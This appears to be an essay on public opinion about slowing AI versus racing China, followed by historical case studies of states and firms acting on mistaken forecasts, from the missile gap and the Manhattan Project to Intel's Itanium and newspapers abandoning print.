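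- Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a poll of 1,001 registered voters from December 12 to 15, 2025. Eight in ten favoured a careful approach to manage potential risks, and two in ten favoured rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China.
- Change Research, a polling firm, surveyed 2,702 registered voters from April 3 to 7, 2026. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if these might cede the lead in AI to China.

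The AI Policy Institute's wording made caution easy to choose by defining the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use. A voter worried about China could pick it for that reason. When the institute offered a starker choice, 50% wanted the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and testing. Only 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China. Fox News did not tell respondents that the country would lose its lead by being careful, so those who thought it would not could choose care without giving anything up. Change Research told its respondents that this might happen, which makes its result the most informative of the three. The firm had found a similar majority in March 2025, in a survey where most voters also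 supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress.

Comparing the Gallup and Fox polls can't isolate the effect of naming China. Among respondents who made a choice, about one in ten preferred speed in Gallup's poll, against one in five in Fox's. The difference is in the direction that a race framing would produce, but the questions also offered different alternatives to speed, Gallup interviewed all adults while Fox interviewed only registered voters, and the polls took place months apart.

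Two surveys asked about AI safeguards and competition with China separately, so they do not show which people would choose if they could not have both. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that more people supported guardrails and copyright protection than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members' work AI threatens, commissioned that survey. The other is the September survey behind AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same of competing with China.

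Americans' desire for caution does not seem to come from a belief that they are winning. In Pew's survey, 36% said China was more advanced in AI and only 12% said the United States was. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think their country was ahead (17% against 9%), and also more likely to call its leadership extremely or very important (54% against 34%). If support for the race came mainly from fear of being behind, the party more likely to think the country was ahead should care less about leading. Support for caution also has limits. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18, found that very few wanted to stop AI completely, and that most thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Many of the same people wanted development to slow down. They may want both countries to slow down with America in front,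 which is consistent, but their own government cannot achieve it alone.

### Do people think the course can still change?

Pollsters seldom ask directly whether people think AI's effects are inevitable. In the February 2026 Change Research survey of 1,741 registered voters, 70% expected AI to make their lives somewhat or very different within five years. In Britain, nearly six in ten agreed with a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, according to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). These answers don't show that people think the changes are inevitable, because someone can expect a change and still think a law could prevent it.

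Confidence in government is a somewhat better measure. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (RealClearPolling, 2026) reports that the share of voters in Fox News polls who were confident that the federal government could properly regulate AI was 39% in 2023 and 36% in January 2026. A three-point fall could easily be chance in polls of ordinary size. Some of the doubters may also distrust the federal government on everything, rather than think AI is especially hard to control.

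Interviews come closer to showing resignation. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, 11 of 20 participants discussed AI's rapid spread and expected that it would inevitably reach health care, so it "may as well be embraced". A nurse practitioner said, "It's going to happen, isn't it?" Ron Theusch, a truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times, fears losing his job to self-driving trucks and says there is nothing he can do to control AI. Both expect much the same thing, but only the driver is afraid of it. Neither interview shows what they would have done if they had expected something different.

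Larger surveys link some related beliefs to more support for rules and others to less. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people who worried that AI might become uncontrollable were more likely to want stricter rules. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which uses a 2023 survey of American adults, found less support for slowing AI among people with less trust in the government. These results are compatible, because fear of losing control of AI is a reason to want a law, but people who doubt the government's ability to control it have less reason to seek one. Only this doubt resembles resignation, and the survey measured support for slowing AI, which takes less effort than joining a campaign for it.

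Fatalists, who think AI's course is fixed, could be less active than other people even if their belief did not hold them back. Suppose a town has 100 union members, 20 of them fatalists, and 100 other workers, 80 of them fatalists. Half the union members and a tenth of the other workers sign a petition on AI, and within each group fatalists are as likely to sign as non-fatalists. Then 18 of the 100 fatalists sign, compared with 42 of the 100 non-fatalists, entirely because fewer fatalists are union members.

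Causation can also run the other way. Someone who doesn't want to go to meetings may decide that meetings are useless. *From Locus of Control to Fear*, a study of young Arab adults, measured how much they fear AI and whether they think their lives depend on their own actions or on outside forces. It notes that answers collected at one time cannot show which of the two influences the other. Surveys could also miss a real discouraging effect if the people most alarmed by AI were both the most fatalistic and the most active. An experiment that randomly assigned some people to hear claims of inevitability would avoid these problems.

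Some people act against AI when there is something local to oppose. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) cites data showing that a record number of data centres were cancelled in the first quarter of 2026 amid local resistance. Residents can oppose a data centre in their own county without believing they can stop AI, and their reasons may include the price of electricity.

### Majority opinion and policy

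RAND's researchers concluded in 2025 that public opinion matched policy. Five months later, Jones wrote about the Human Artistry Campaign's survey and saw a "disconnect" between the two. RAND had asked how much people wanted to lead in AI, and most Americans agree with their government on that, but they disagree with it about what to give up in order to lead. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In AP-NORC's September survey, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, while President Trump opposed a slowdown.

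Policy sometimes matches opinion. In April 2025, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues found that 58% of Americans wanted strict government regulation of AI (*Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 2025). That summer the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The researchers do not claim that voters caused this, and 17 Republican governors, among other officials, had also opposed the moratorium.

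A majority in a poll puts little pressure on a government if few people vote on the issue or agree on a remedy. According to the Los Angeles Times, few Americans think either party handles AI better, so a voter who wants AI slowed has no obvious party to choose. Fox's respondents were split over who should oversee AI, with 28% naming the industry itself, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of opinion on military AI in nine countries, notes that a policy can rest on a "permissive consensus", in which people tolerate what they have not demanded. The wish to lead that Pew and RAND recorded may work this way, by giving officials who already favour speed a popular justification. But most voters prefer rules when asked to choose, so public demand can't explain why a government refuses to make rules. If race framing has sped up American policy, it has probably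 done so mainly through what officials believe or find useful to say.

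## Arms built against misjudged rivals

Officials may act on a mistaken belief about a rival for years before anyone can check it. Historians of past arms races often have records from both sides, so they can compare what leaders feared with what the rival had. Building a missile or a bomb isn't the same as handing decisions to AI, but these cases can show how a belief about a rival affects a state's actions, and what happens when the belief turns out to be wrong.

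### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed in a "missile gap", a growing Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The belief grew out of an earlier mistake about bombers. At a Moscow air show on July 13, 1955, American attachés counted 28 new long-range bombers. US Air Force intelligence assumed the Soviet Union had built about twice as many, and the official 1956 estimate predicted 500 within four or five years.

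Economists at the CIA doubted this because the planes' tail numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. This suggested that the factory made planes in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. Before the two sides could settle the matter, the Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4. The journalist Fred Kaplan writes, in a history reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection published by the CIA, that Air Force intelligence essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number 500.

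In November 1957, the official US estimate was that the Soviet Union would have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if it hurried. The United States planned to have 65 of its Atlas missiles by 1961. No one had seen a Soviet ICBM deployed at a launch site, so analysts relied on factory floor space and what they believed Soviet aims to be. By the summer of 1958 they had detected only six ICBM tests, although the American firm that made the Atlas thought a missile needed at least twenty before it was ready for use. The CIA slowly lowered its forecasts. The table compares the February 1960 estimate with the number of launchers the Soviet Union actually had, as given in Bird and Bird's collection.

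| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force estimate | Official estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

In mid-1961 the United States had 42 ICBMs and another 80 missiles on submarines, which put it ahead of the Soviet Union.

Part of the error came from comparing different things. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* points out that until January 1960 the Pentagon estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, and people compared that with how many the United States planned to build. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also wanted Americans to overestimate Soviet strength. He announced in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and later told his son that the real number mattered less than the fact that "Americans believed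 in our power".

In August 1960 the US Air Force, which would get most of the money for new missiles, predicted 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, predicted 200, and the CIA's director chose 400. These financial interests may well explain why the services disagreed so widely about the same evidence, but not why even the lowest forecast was more than twice the true figure of 91. All the forecasters expected the Soviet Union to deploy its first ICBM widely, but its leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to build only a few of these cumbersome missiles and wait for a better one.

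People outside the intelligence agencies had little chance of noticing the dispute. Analysts at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, tested their conclusions by assuming that the Soviets would attack with only 150 or 250 missiles. They thought this was cautious because they hadn't heard that some agencies expected as few as 50.

In 1958 President Eisenhower asked an aide to find out what had become of the bomber gap, and the answer made him sceptical about the missile gap. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, he said in January 1961 that the bomber gap had always been a fiction and that the missile gap showed "every sign of being the same". By then John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap and won the presidency. Day's *Of myths and missiles* rejects the common story that the truth about the gap was kept from Kennedy until he took office.

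Proof took longer, since analysts had to show that missiles were absent from a very large country. The first usable satellite photographs came in August 1960, but they covered too little of it. In the spring of 1961 a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, told the CIA and the British that Khrushchev was bluffing. By September satellites had covered over half of the areas most likely to hold missiles, and the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), dated September 21, lowered the estimate of Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented and put the number at about 50.

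### A thousand Minutemen

The United States had already acted on its fears after Sputnik, when it began or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. *Promise and Power* (Shapley, 2013) describes how Kennedy ordered faster production of Polaris, a submarine-launched missile, on January 30, 1961, and again in March. Four days before the first order, analysts had briefed Kennedy's secretary of defence, Robert McNamara. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on that briefing, they concluded that the country could keep a strong ability to retaliate even against threats far larger than any the intelligence agencies reported.

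But the biggest plan came after the correction. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, which reached the White House shortly after September 23, recommended increasing the total of ICBMs and Polaris missiles from 122 in mid-1961 to 1,887 in mid-1967. About a thousand of these would be Minutemen, a new and cheaper ICBM.

McNamara put Soviet strength at 25 to 50 launchers, rather than relying on the old estimates, and based his argument on what the Soviet Union might build next. He thought it would have 200 to 400 ICBMs by mid-1964, and wrote that its later plans depended on decisions its leaders might not yet have made. He wanted the United States to avoid being seriously outnumbered and to have enough missiles to survive a surprise attack and still destroy Soviet bases. Even on the Air Force's forecast, the two countries would have had about 850 ICBMs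 each in mid-1964. An estimate made closer to that date, and published by the State Department, put the Soviet figure at 205 to 235, near the bottom of McNamara's range.

Some officials thought at the time that he was asking for too much. Carl Kaysen, who worked on Kennedy's National Security Council staff, recalled in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that he and his colleagues thought five or six hundred land-based missiles would be enough, partly because the estimate of Soviet forces had just fallen sharply. He gave political reasons for the higher number, including what Kennedy and other Democrats had said in the campaign and the Air Force's demand for far more. Kaysen was speaking a quarter of a century later and had lost the argument, but *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* confirms that the services called the programme too small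 while several of Kennedy's own staff called it too big.

If Kaysen is right, the missile gap still influenced the budget after officials had stopped believing in it, because politicians had made promises based on it. According to the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, Kennedy secretly recorded a later conversation in which McNamara told him that "a myth in the country" had done great harm.

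The Soviet Union then built a large force. A Pentagon paper from the mid-1960s, held by the National Security Archive, forecast that it would have 660 to 1,000 land-based missiles by 1971, when it actually had well over a thousand. This could be a self-fulfilling prophecy that took ten years. Americans feared a large Soviet force that didn't exist and built a large force of their own, which gave Soviet leaders a reason to build the one Americans had feared. McNamara himself spoke of a nuclear "action-reaction phenomenon" in a 1967 speech, summarised in the University of Toronto's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*. But the order of events doesn't prove that the American buildup caused the Soviet one. Before a single Minuteman was in service, the estimate of September 1961 already judged that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as practicable.

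### The atomic bomb after Germany dropped out

*Are you really in a race?* says the missile gap and the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, were two races that began from the same kind of mistake. The paper is right about the mistake, but fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. On August 2, 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, written with the physicist Leo Szilard, that warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb.

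Roosevelt approved serious funding only in October 1941. In June 1942 the German leadership decided against a full-scale attempt to build a bomb. Most of the American project took place after that decision, which Allied leaders did not know about. Late in 1944 an Allied scientific mission reached Strasbourg and found papers showing that German physicists were far from building a bomb.

The project carried on. By then it had employed well over 100,000 people at once and had built most of its huge plants, so finishing cost far less than starting would have. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had joined the project because he feared a German bomb. Once it was clear that there would be none, he asked to leave Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapon, but very few of his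 colleagues did the same.

The correction removed only one reason for building the bomb, and the war with Japan was another. Rotblat also recalled hearing the project's military head, General Leslie Groves, say in early 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Germany never responded, because it was defeated and had no project to speed up. But the fear of Germany helped to start a race with the Soviet Union, which was then an ally. The Soviets learned of the work through spies, greatly expanded their own effort after Hiroshima and tested a bomb in 1949.

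### Disbelief in a rival's restraint

A state can also overestimate a rival by refusing to believe that it has stopped. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States then destroyed its stocks. In 1972 both superpowers signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. The Soviet government then secretly expanded its programme, much of it through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme, which covered diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

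Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head and moved to the United States in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues thought Nixon's announcement was a trick. American intelligence may have encouraged this belief. The FBI used double agents to feed Soviet spies false information about American chemical weapons, and the former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that some of it also suggested the United States was secretly working on biological weapons. Nobody has shown how much this deception influenced Soviet leaders.

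Alibek says he learned the truth in December 1991, when he toured American sites as an inspector and found no weapons programme. In 1992 the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the Soviet programme had existed and ordered an end to the offensive work. The Soviet Union had been racing alone for about twenty years. The United States spent more on defence against biological weapons in the 1980s but did not start making them again. Soviet secrecy and suspicion of American secrecy were enough to sustain the false belief without any response from the United States.

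Disbelief is only part of the explanation. The Soviet programme dated from the 1920s, and people had built careers in its institutes. Influential biologists, notably Yuri Ovchinnikov of the Academy of Sciences, promoted military work in the early 1970s partly because it brought money to genetics, a field Stalin had crippled. Even a government that believed Nixon could have seen an advantage in being the only one with the weapons. The people who say they were afraid had helped break a treaty, so they had reason to present the work as defensive.

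### Kennedy's forecast

On March 21, 1963, President Kennedy told reporters that in the 1970s a president might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear-armed countries. Four countries had nuclear weapons when he spoke. By the end of 1975, China had joined them, India had tested a device that it called peaceful, and Israel probably had weapons, so at most seven countries had them. Nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them.

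Several things probably limited the number of countries with nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. The United States protected allies such as West Germany and Japan, which then had less need of their own bombs, and in the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon weapons work. Suppliers restricted exports of nuclear equipment. Some governments decided against building weapons, as Sweden did after years of research. Most countries that held back had more than one of these reasons, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

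Kennedy's warning may have helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. It paired a frightening prediction with a way to act on it. He said the spread would happen "unless we are successful" and called for a treaty to limit nuclear tests, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed within five months. But Ireland had been campaigning at the United Nations against the spread of nuclear weapons since 1958, and China's first test in October 1964 alarmed governments regardless of any forecast.

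The forecast may also have been far too high from the start. Officials tended to count the countries that could build a bomb, much as they had counted the missiles the Soviet Union could build, and many of those countries never seriously tried. If the forecast was too high, the low number of nuclear states today isn't good evidence that the warning helped stop the spread of nuclear weapons. But the forecast wasn't self-fulfilling either, since very few governments built a bomb, even though those that expected their neighbours to build one had a reason to do it first.

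### Richardson's equations

The English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson was the first to put arms races into equations. Let x and y be the arms of two states. In his model, x grows at the rate ky − ax + g, where k is how strongly the first state reacts to its rival's arms, a is how strongly the cost of its own arms holds it back, and g is the grievance or ambition that would make it arm even against an unarmed rival. The equation for y has the same form.

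If k is 0.5, a is 1 and g is 10 for both states, each settles at 20 units of arms, 10 of which come from reacting to the other. If one state always overestimates its rival's arms by 12 units, it settles at 28, and the rival, which makes no such error, settles at 24. A false belief can therefore enlarge both arsenals, but both drift back to 20 once the first state learns the truth. If k is greater than a, arms grow without limit, whether or not either state is mistaken.

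Richardson tested the model on the years before the First World War. The combined military spending of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other rose from about £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. If the two sides are alike, the yearly increase in this total should rise in a straight line with the total. The figures fit a straight line almost perfectly, with a slope of 0.73.

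That fit is less impressive than it looks, because it rests on four yearly increases and the slope measures only k − a. Two alliances that ignored each other (k = 0) would produce the same line if each raised its spending by a steady proportion of what it already spent. The slope therefore can't distinguish a reaction to the enemy from a negative a, which means that an alliance's own arms spending leads it to spend more.

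Political scientists who later fitted such equations to American and Soviet budgets mostly found that a country's own past spending predicted its next budget far better than its rival's spending did. This counts against a simple pattern of action and reaction, but not decisively, because the Soviet Union kept its true budget secret and researchers had to use Western estimates. John Williams and Michael McGinnis also argued in 1988 that governments try to anticipate each other's plans. If they succeed, they react before the rival spends the money, and a test for delayed reactions will miss the response. In studies of other rivals, the economists Paul Dunne and Ron Smith found signs of mutual reaction between India and Pakistan, but little between Greece and Turkey.

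Wohlstetter (1974), an American strategist, attacked the idea that exaggerated fears had driven a spiral. He pointed out that American strategic budgets had fallen steeply since a peak in 1956–1961. He also argued that after the three years of the missile gap, the United States underestimated future Soviet deployments for much longer. Wohlstetter had a stake in the dispute because he had warned in *Foreign Affairs* in 1959 that American bombers were dangerously exposed. Kaplan shows that his analysis relied on the inflated estimates.

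His point about underestimates is strong, and it rules out any account in which officials always exaggerate. His point about budgets is weaker, because a state can add missiles each year while spending less. McNamara's 1961 plan projected that annual costs for strategic forces would fall from $9.3 billion to $4.1 billion between fiscal years 1962 and 1967, while the number of ICBMs and Polaris missiles rose from 222 to 1,887. A test based only on spending would count this buildup as disarmament.

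### Why the truth changed so little

None of these cases shows a false belief starting a race between states that would otherwise have been at peace. Germany was at war with its neighbours within a month of Einstein's letter. Khrushchev was threatening West Berlin while Americans argued about his ICBMs, and by 1961 he had an estimated 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe. Real hostility would have produced many of the arms anyway. Kaysen and his colleagues fully accepted the corrected figures and still wanted five or six hundred land-based missiles. Fear of a gap, campaign promises and pressure from the Air Force might account for the other 400 or 500 of the thousand Minutemen.

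The Air Force pressed for more missiles almost regardless of the evidence. It wanted more when it expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds, and when the estimate fell to 25 it still proposed 2,300 Minutemen by 1967. The Joint Chiefs of Staff later defended their own higher request as necessary to keep a "clear margin of superiority", according to another State Department *Editorial Note*. A service that wants superiority has no reason to stop asking for weapons when it learns that it is already ahead. Without the missile gap, the Air Force would probably have found another argument, as it had when the bomber gap was disproved. The scare may have mattered more for winning over people who didn't share the Air Force's interest in superiority, such as voters and members of Congress.

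Correcting an estimate of a rival's arms also only partly settled how many to build. Satellite photographs showed how many missiles the Soviet Union had in 1961, but McNamara was buying for 1967 and could not learn from photographs what Soviet leaders would decide by then. Richardson's model leaves out this uncertainty, and it lets states shed arms as easily as they acquire them. In practice, a missile in a silo lasts for decades, and by the time the Allies learned that Germany had no atomic bomb, the plants for their own were already running.

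Doubt was more useful before the weapons were ordered. Eisenhower's scepticism helped him resist calls for a crash programme while he was president. But much of his evidence came from secret U-2 spy flights, which he would not reveal even to the senators who accused him of neglecting the country's defence. He could restrain his own budget, but his opponents still made promises that the next administration would have to keep.

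## Technologies declared inevitable before AI

Companies, like governments, sometimes have to act on a forecast before anyone can check it. A computer maker that will need a new processor in five years has to decide now whether to design one or plan to buy one. In the 1990s several makers faced this decision because of a processor that did not yet exist.

### Intel's Itanium

At the time, most makers of powerful business computers designed their own processors. Hewlett-Packard (HP) had PA-RISC, Digital had Alpha, Silicon Graphics had MIPS, Sun had SPARC and IBM had Power. Intel's x86 processors dominated personal computers. In 1994 Intel and HP announced that they would jointly develop a new processor design, later named Itanium, for large computers. *Intel's Huge Bet Turns Iffy* (Markoff and Lohr, 2002) reports that the companies planned to deliver it in late 1997. Programmers would have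 to rewrite their software for it.

In the autumn of 1997, when nobody could yet buy or test Intel's Itanium chip, Slater (1997) wrote in Microprocessor Report, a chip industry newsletter, that it "seems inevitable" that Intel's dominance would spread to workstations and servers unless the company blundered badly. He called the new design "still a paper tiger", but he was confident mainly because Compaq, Dell, IBM, Digital, Hitachi and others had promised to build machines around it. He argued that Itanium only had to be "pretty good", not a breakthrough, because so many backers would probably give it a critical mass that no rival had reached.

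The first Itanium machines went on sale in June 2001. Markoff and Lohr report that the project cost an estimated $5 billion and that the first version was slower than Intel's own Pentium chips. Intel (2001) expected about 25 manufacturers to offer more than 35 models that year, but customers bought only a few thousand machines with the first chip.

The market-research firm IDC greatly overestimated Itanium sales. A chart of its data in EEJournal (2011) shows forecasts of $5 billion for 2000, $15 billion for 2001 and about $37 billion for 2002. In 2000 IDC also predicted $28 billion for 2004, according to The Register (2004). Actual sales that year were $1.4 billion, or 5% of the forecast, by IDC's later count. The firm then predicted $6.6 billion for 2009. At the end of that year HP, which by then made nearly all Itanium machines, was selling them at a rate of about $3.5 billion a year.

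Customers did want processors that handled data in 64-bit blocks, as Itanium did, but most of them bought a different kind. In 2003 Intel's smaller rival AMD released Opteron, which added this ability to the x86 design and still ran existing software. The Register's *Itanium sales fall $13.4bn shy of $14bn forecast* (2004) reports that 60,000 Opteron servers and 5,665 Itanium servers shipped in the second quarter of 2004, although the Itanium servers brought in more money because they were so expensive. Intel soon added the same feature to its own x86 chips and shipped its last Itanium in 2021.

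### Which manufacturers acted on the forecast

Silicon Graphics moved first, in April 1998, when it cancelled its next major MIPS processor and all later ones and planned to use Itanium instead. Intel did not finish designing the first Itanium until more than a year later. Gwennap (1998), in *Silicon Graphics, MIPS Part Ways*, projected that the best MIPS chip of 1999 would be about half as fast as Itanium, and thought this gap contributed to the decision. The projection assumed Itanium would arrive on time, but the chip was late.

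But Silicon Graphics had other reasons to abandon MIPS. It had been through several disappointing quarters, and it was too small to design entire computers profitably. Microprocessor Report (1997) reports that the company had already dropped one MIPS chip because simulations predicted poor performance. Gwennap expected MIPS to fall behind every other company's designs as well as Intel's, so Silicon Graphics might have given it up even if Intel had never announced Itanium.

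The company then partly changed its mind. By March 1999, it had committed to at least two more generations of the existing MIPS design in case Intel was late, according to The Register's *Silicon Graphics looks to MIPS to cover Merced delays* (1999). In 2002 its executives still called MIPS part of their core platform. But Gwennap (1999), in *Server Chips Slip; RISCs Regroup*, judged that the earlier announcement had crippled the company's ability to improve its processors, despite incentives for the designers to stay.

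Compaq gave up a much stronger design, Alpha, which it had acquired when it bought Digital in 1998. Gwennap named Alpha the fastest processor on the market that year. In June 2001, Compaq and Intel (2001) announced that all of Compaq's 64-bit servers would use Itanium by 2004, and that Intel would offer jobs to several hundred of Compaq's engineers and other specialists. They called Itanium a "high-volume platform", but the first machines went on sale only that month, so the high volume was still a prediction about what other buyers would do.

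Compaq's chief executive, Michael Capellas, denied in eWeek's *Compaq CEO Explains Processor Shift* (2001) that the reasons for the move were purely economic, and said that customers wanted a single common design. According to eWeek's *So Long Alpha, Hello Itanium* (2001), another senior executive acknowledged that the need to cut costs had contributed. Compaq did need to save money, because its revenue was falling. But buying processors saves the most when the supplier can spread the design cost over many customers, so the forecast of high volume may have made Itanium look cheaper than it was.

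HP's case is different because HP had helped invent Itanium and had always intended it to replace PA-RISC. An analyst quoted by Markoff and Lohr estimated that dropping PA-RISC and Alpha, which HP acquired when it bought Compaq in 2002, would save HP $200 million to $400 million a year.

IBM and Sun heard the same forecasts and kept their own processors. Sun's chief executive told Slater that the company would "absolutely not" build Itanium machines. Gwennap pointed out in 1998 that both companies earned enough from their own designs to fund further development. The forecast thus seems to have most influenced manufacturers that were already struggling to pay for their own chips, as one would expect if they were close to their belief thresholds. In the second quarter of 2008, IBM's Power machines took 42% of the combined revenue of the three surviving families, Sun's took 32% and Itanium machines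 took 26%.

Some of the damage that people attributed to the forecast probably had another cause. Nearly every high-end processor competing with Itanium fell behind schedule in 1998, and Gwennap joked that Itanium's first public appearance had cast a shadow over the industry. But Itanium fell behind too, and he also suggested that processors had become harder to design, which would explain all the delays.

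The forecast that Itanium would displace its rivals was half right. MIPS, Alpha and PA-RISC disappeared from large computers, partly because their owners expected Itanium to beat them. But the loss of those processors didn't make customers want Itanium, and they could still choose IBM, Sun or cheap x86 machines.

### How an early announcement can decide a market

Economists had modeled part of this before Intel and HP began. In *Installed Base and Compatibility*, Farrell and Saloner (1986) studied markets in which a machine is worth more to its owner if many others own the same kind, for example because programmers write more software for it. They showed that announcing a new product early can make it succeed when it would otherwise have failed, and that this can leave buyers worse off overall.

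For example, suppose six firms need a computer this year and four more will need one next year. The old kind is worth 10 to its owner, and a new kind that goes on sale next year is worth 12. Either is worth 1 more for each other firm that owns the same kind. If the first six firms haven't heard of the new kind, they buy the old one. Each of the later four would then get at least 16 from the old kind and at most 15 from the new one, so they buy the old kind too. Each of the ten firms ends up with 19, for a total of 190.

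Now suppose the maker announces the new kind this year, and waiting for it costs each of the first six firms 4. A firm that expects the other five to wait would get 10 by buying the old kind and 17 by waiting, so it waits. The later four also buy the new kind and get 21 each. The total is 186, less than before, even though the announcement was true and the new machine is better. If each of the six had expected the others to buy the old kind, they would all have bought it, so the announcement changes the outcome only if it also persuades each firm that the others will wait.

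Itanium only partly fits Farrell and Saloner's model, in which buyers postpone their purchases. Itanium's future customers kept buying. According to Gwennap's figures, sales of computers based on the competing designs rose from $50.6 billion in 1997 to $52.9 billion in 1998, although they might have risen faster without the announcement. The manufacturers did react, because they had to plan years ahead, while a customer who needed a server in 1998 could compare the machines already on sale.

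### The University of Virginia and online courses

In 2012 several leading American universities began offering free online courses to anyone, and commentators predicted that the courses would transform higher education. On June 8 the two most senior members of the University of Virginia's governing board, Helen Dragas and Mark Kington, asked the university's president, Teresa Sullivan, to resign, and she agreed. After protests by professors, students and alumni, the board unanimously reinstated her on June 26.

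Emails show that Dragas and Kington were worried about being late. The Nation's *Sullivan Resignation Spotlights Debate About Online Education* reports that on May 31 Dragas sent Kington a newspaper article about the "coming revolution" in higher education. The Hook's *Dragas to Kington* reports on other messages under the headline "Why we can't afford to wait". In public, Dragas warned of a "coming tsunami" of online learning and argued that higher education could no longer make decisions gradually.

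Online courses were only one of Dragas's concerns. *College and University Governance* (2013), an investigation by the American Association of University Professors, lists ten problems she published on June 21, including declining research funding, low pay for professors and the lack of a long-term financial plan. The state's share of the university's budget had fallen from 24% to less than 6% in twenty years. Dragas also denied that the board wanted to impose distance learning. The association campaigns for professors to have a say in running universities, so it was not neutral, but it quotes her statements at length.

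The way Dragas won support may matter as much as her reasons. Over several weeks she spoke to each board member separately. The association heard that only one objected outright, and that some of the others, perhaps most, went along because they thought she knew more about the university than they did. None asked for a meeting of the whole board or contacted Sullivan. A belief that the university had no time to lose could therefore lead to a major decision without the members discussing as a group whether it was true.

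The decision concerned who should lead the university, and it had little visible effect on whether the university offered online courses. The university joined Coursera, a company founded by two Stanford professors, that summer. But eCampus News' *U-Va. deans hatched online plan the day Teresa Sullivan was asked to* (2012) reports that the deans had begun planning the venture on the day the board asked Sullivan to resign. They may have been responding to the same predictions as Dragas, or to what they had seen of the courses.

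The free courses were much less disruptive than the word "tsunami" suggests. *The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) found that only about 3% of people who registered for Harvard and MIT courses in 2017–18 completed them. Completion is a harsh measure, because registration was free and many people only wanted to look around. Paid online degrees have also grown considerably. But a university that waited a year or two before offering free courses would have lost little.

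### Newspapers that gave up on print too early

Many American newspaper executives came to believe that print was dying and that they had to move their readers online. Iris Chyi, who studies journalism at the University of Texas at Austin, argues that they neglected print, which people still wanted, in favour of an inferior online product. *Reality Check* (Chyi and Tenenboim, 2017) followed 51 large newspapers from 2007 to 2015. The printed editions lost many readers, but in 2015 they still reached more than a quarter of adults in their home areas. The newspapers' websites reached about a tenth, hardly more than in 2007.

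Chyi and Tenenboim also studied newspapers' print prices. Publishers raised subscription prices steeply after 2008 to make up for lost advertising, while circulation fell. If they did so because they thought print had no future, their forecast may have contributed to the decline it predicted. But a publisher who expected print to survive might also have raised prices because of the lost advertising revenue. Advertising revenue at American newspapers fell by more than half between 2006 and 2016, largely because advertisers had found cheaper ways to reach people online.

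Steve Buttry, a journalist who had long urged newspapers to put digital publishing first, replied that most had never done so. In his view, they had protected print and built cautious websites that imitated it, so the weak results showed only that a half-hearted attempt had failed. Chyi's figures also leave out readers outside a newspaper's local area, who matter a great deal to The New York Times, which now has many times more digital subscribers than print ones. But few local newspapers could hope for a national audience, so the Times's success does not show that they chose well.

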